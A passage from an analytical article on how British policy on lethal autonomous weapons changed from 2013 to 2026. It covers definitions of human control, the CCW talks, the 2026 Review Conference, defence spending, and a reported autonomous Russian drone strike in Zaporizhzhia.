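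In a follow-up letter sent before the end of June 2013, Burt again kept the option of development open. The campaign group Article 36 replied that Britain already had weapons that could detect and engage individual targets with substantial autonomy, within fairly narrow parameters. The group wanted ministers to stop repeating that IHL must be followed and to define the human control they had promised.

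## How the British position changed from 2013 to 2026

### Definition and human control

After the 2013 debate, the campaign group Article 36 asked ministers to define the human control they had promised. The Ministry of Defence issued new doctrine on unmanned aircraft in September 2017, which defined autonomous weapons but did not define human control.

The doctrine, JDP 0-30.2, kept the demanding test from JDN 2/11. An autonomous weapon had to have "the ability to understand higher-level intent" and to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry renewed its commitment not to develop such weapons and its promise of human control, which it still described only as a person setting the machine's parameters. The new element was an admission that other states defined autonomous weapons differently. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed this in *The new UK joint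 doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, but thought the pledge nearly worthless because the ministry was giving up a machine that it said might never exist. The pledge would not cover a computer that chose targets repeatedly if nobody claimed that it understood its operator's intent.

In April 2018, the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence made a similar complaint in its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, finding the British definition out of step with those of most other governments. It asked for a panel of military and AI experts to agree on new wording within eight months. In June, the government replied that the ministry had no plans to change the definition. Burt had accepted Heyns's much broader definition in the Commons in 2013, so the government had moved backwards on this point.

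In June 2022 the ministry changed its approach. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its policy on military AI, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or only setting its operating parameters beforehand. The ministry explained that constant supervision could be an unnecessary constraint, since a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles might have to fire faster than anyone could react. Burt had given Flynn much the same answer in 2013.

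The 2022 policy was clearer than Burt's position in that it applied to weapons that select and attack targets, whether or not they could understand anything. The ministry and its critics were now discussing the same machines. But Burt had said Britain would not develop such weapons, whereas the new policy allowed them with whatever human involvement the ministry judged the circumstances to require. "Involvement" is also a looser word than the "control" that Lord Astor had promised.

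In December 2023, a second Lords committee, set up to examine AI in weapon systems, pressed the government again in its report *Proceed with Caution*. The committee was surprised that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and suggested one very close to the definition Burt had accepted ten years earlier.

In February 2024 the government declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. It argued that campaigners and other states tended to treat any definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and that this threatened British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. Ministers had also used an undefined term to reassure Parliament in 2013, but Burt had never made this security argument.

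It is unclear how far Burt's statement that Britain had "no intention of developing" fully autonomous weapons still applies. No minister seems to have withdrawn it. The government did not repeat it in the paper it sent to the CCW in November 2025, in a Foreign Office answer on autonomous weapons that month, or in another on military AI in October 2026. All three dealt mainly with diplomacy, so the omission may mean little. The larger difficulty is that the government has declined to define a fully autonomous weapon. The 2022 test is still in force, and a weapon that picks its own targets can pass it.

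### A treaty or existing law

Burt had said that Britain would rather discuss these weapons in the CCW, and in November 2013 states agreed to do so. They first met in May 2014 and adopted the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for roughly what Heyns had called LARs. When they met again in April 2015, the Foreign Office told the *Guardian* that it saw no need for a ban because IHL already regulated the area sufficiently. Lomax had said the same in Geneva two years before.

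A Group of Governmental Experts took over the talks in 2017. In December 2021 the convention's Sixth Review Conference could not agree to open negotiations on new rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed major military powers for blocking a majority of states.

Britain became more willing to see rules written down. In 2013 Burt told the Commons that existing law would stop anyone from developing an unlawful robot. In March 2023 Britain joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. These included prohibitions, for example on weapons that by their nature could not be used in line with IHL, but they were based on what the law already required.

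That year Britain also voted for the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, which the Assembly adopted in December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views but did not commit anyone to a treaty. The CCW's members, meanwhile, told the expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase allowed governments to work on the same document whether or not they wanted a treaty. The group's Dutch chair revised this "rolling text" from session to session.

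Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that countries were deploying AI for military use "without agreed rules" and that Britain would lead again. Asked the following month whether the government supported a treaty, a defence minister said only that Britain was working constructively within the CCW. In May 2025, at UN discussions in New York, Britain helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the best chance of progress. Moyes (2025), writing for the campaign group Article 36 in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, interpreted the statement as an attempt to keep discussion of the subject out of New York.

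This preference for Geneva was tested on 5 September 2025, when Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 states that the rolling text was ready for negotiation. Britain was not one of the 42. They included Sierra Leone, one of the two states that had plainly backed Heyns's moratorium in 2013, and Pakistan, which had wanted a ban. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members also joined, so Burt's comparison with France no longer helped the government.

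Moyes called joining the statement "a very low level of ask". The statement did not bind its supporters to any particular rule, and they wanted to negotiate in the forum Britain preferred. It also left out a prohibition campaigners wanted, on autonomous weapons that target people.

#### The government's reasons

Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, gave the government's reasoning that November in reply to an MP who had asked whether the government supported negotiations in 2027 for a treaty on LAWS. He did not say yes or no. According to the answer published by UK Parliament, he called the CCW "inclusive, expert and consensus based" and said its conclusions would therefore have the most meaningful impact. He described Britain's aim as agreement on "appropriate norms and standards".

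In a working paper dated eight days later, the United Kingdom (2025) praised the rolling text as the expert group's best opportunity to fulfil its mandate, but treated it as the basis for "further discussions and deliberations". British officials thought that states still had to settle how to characterise the weapons and how IHL applied to them. Both questions had divided Griffith and Burt. The officials described the group's one remaining year as "good time".

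A serious argument supports this position. The countries most likely to build autonomous weapons take part in the CCW, and a treaty they refused to join would restrain only its signatories. Britain would then have given up weapons that an enemy kept. This fear also explains the government's answer to the Lords in 2024 and Burt's closing remarks about denying troops legitimate capabilities.

However, consensus gives each of those countries a veto. Moyes thought it possible, "bordering on likely", that Russia, the United States or another state would block negotiations or insist on something weaker than a treaty. British practice on other weapons also weakens the government's case. In the same working paper, the United Kingdom promised to keep urging states to join the conventions on landmines and cluster munitions. Britain evidently still considers both conventions worthwhile, although governments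 negotiated them outside the CCW and without several major military powers.

In October 2026, an MP asked how Britain was cooperating with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran listed a UN resolution on military AI, a series of international meetings on its responsible use, and work within NATO. None of these imposes binding rules on weapons. Kumaran's reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), did not mention autonomous weapons or the CCW, although the Review Conference that would decide the future of the talks was a month away.

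#### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty mostly accept that IHL applies to these weapons, but object that its general rules do not specify how much a person must know or decide before a machine attacks. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop IHL, said that whoever uses an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) therefore called for negotiations on a new CCW protocol, and warned that the weapons were already in use and spreading fast.

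British policy counts setting a weapon's parameters as human involvement. A commander who sets an area, a time limit and a type of target has made a decision, but may know little about the particular people the weapon will find there. A treaty could limit the area, the time or the targets, whereas the British test leaves all three to case-by-case judgement.

By 2026 campaigners were willing to start with less than they wanted. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the expert group's draft and begin negotiations. It valued the draft's provisions on predictability, traceability and accountability, and thought states could later add a ban on systems that target people and references to human rights law.

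#### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations (2026) transcript. By that day, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the membership. Automated Decision Research had also recorded 130 states that generally supported binding rules.

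States agreed on the report but differed widely over what should follow. At a preparatory meeting days later, New Zealand wanted negotiations on binding rules, whereas France hoped for a mandate to discuss a future instrument. The American delegate welcomed the report for advancing states' understanding of how existing law applied. Russia's delegate said the only answer to problems with conventional weapons was full compliance with existing rules, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Russia's position is close to the one Burt took in 2013.

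The Review Conference met in Geneva in November. At its midpoint, 98 states favoured binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They did not get a mandate to negotiate them. The conference extended work on an instrument for two years and left open whether the instrument would have legal force. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the result as a "minimal consensus".

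The outcome was close to what Britain had asked for a year earlier, which was more discussion in the CCW based on the existing text. It also left Britain as free as Burt had wanted. Thirteen years after Heyns proposed a pause until states agreed on a framework, they had a draft but had not decided whether it would be binding.

### Spending, partners and a drone in Zaporizhzhia

British military plans changed much more than British diplomacy. At the time of the debate, Taranis had not yet flown and, according to Burt, the ministry funded no research into fully autonomous weapons. In June 2025 the Strategic Defence Review, written by outside reviewers, recommended greater use of AI and autonomy throughout the conventional forces. It also proposed a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons by 2027. The government accepted all of the review's recommendations.

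The Defence Investment Plan of 2026 allocated more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). This does not show that Britain is buying LARs, because "autonomous systems" can include aircraft that only navigate by themselves or boats that search for mines. But the ministry now freely describes things it is buying as "autonomous", after years of defining the word very narrowly.

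Andy Burnham signed a partnership with Ukraine on 24 August 2026, on his first foreign trip as prime minister. It made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where Britain can train military AI on battlefield data. On 22 September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, partly to help the two countries' forces work together. Cole and Wilkinson supported investment in military AI but wanted mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use it. They also warned that Britain was becoming more dependent on American technology.

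Their account of the war in Iran raises a further problem for the British test. An algorithm reportedly selected a school as a target for an American strike, using allegedly outdated data, and the people overseeing it did not catch the mistake. Whether their involvement was "context-appropriate" depends on what they had the time and information to check, which the phrase does not specify.

On the day Burnham signed the Ukrainian agreement, the *New York Times* reported that a Russian drone had killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no person making the final choice of target. The drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna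 Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths.

An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and it followed the route by comparing the ground with stored images. As it drew near, it was meant to choose its own point of attack from the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise, apparently propane tanks. With most drones that use machine vision, an operator picks the target and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it. This drone failed to get around a building and blew up nearby without reaching a tank.

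The evidence is good but not complete. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) listed Ukrainian investigators' reasons for thinking that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, none of the group of about six was transmitting, and each wreck that reporters saw contained a small Nvidia computer. Investigators had also read the code that showed what the drone could recognise. But the findings came from one side in the war, and the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukraine is testing its own systems that select targets independently, though no deaths have been reported.

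Burt had told the Commons that fully autonomous weapons were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all". Under the definition he accepted from Griffith, "many years" was reasonable, since the attack came thirteen years later, but his doubt that such weapons would ever exist was wrong if the Ukrainian account is correct, because the drone selected a target after launch and nobody could intervene.

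Burt's forecast has not failed, however, under the ministry's 2017 definition. A drone that recognises propane tanks does not understand anyone's intent, so the ministry would have classed it as automated. The drone might also satisfy part of the 2022 test, because an operator chose the petrol station and other people chose what the software would look for. The ministry could still reject such a weapon if it judged that use in a city full of civilians required closer human involvement. Neither the 2022 policy nor the text agreed in Geneva obliges the ministry to explain that judgement to Parliament.
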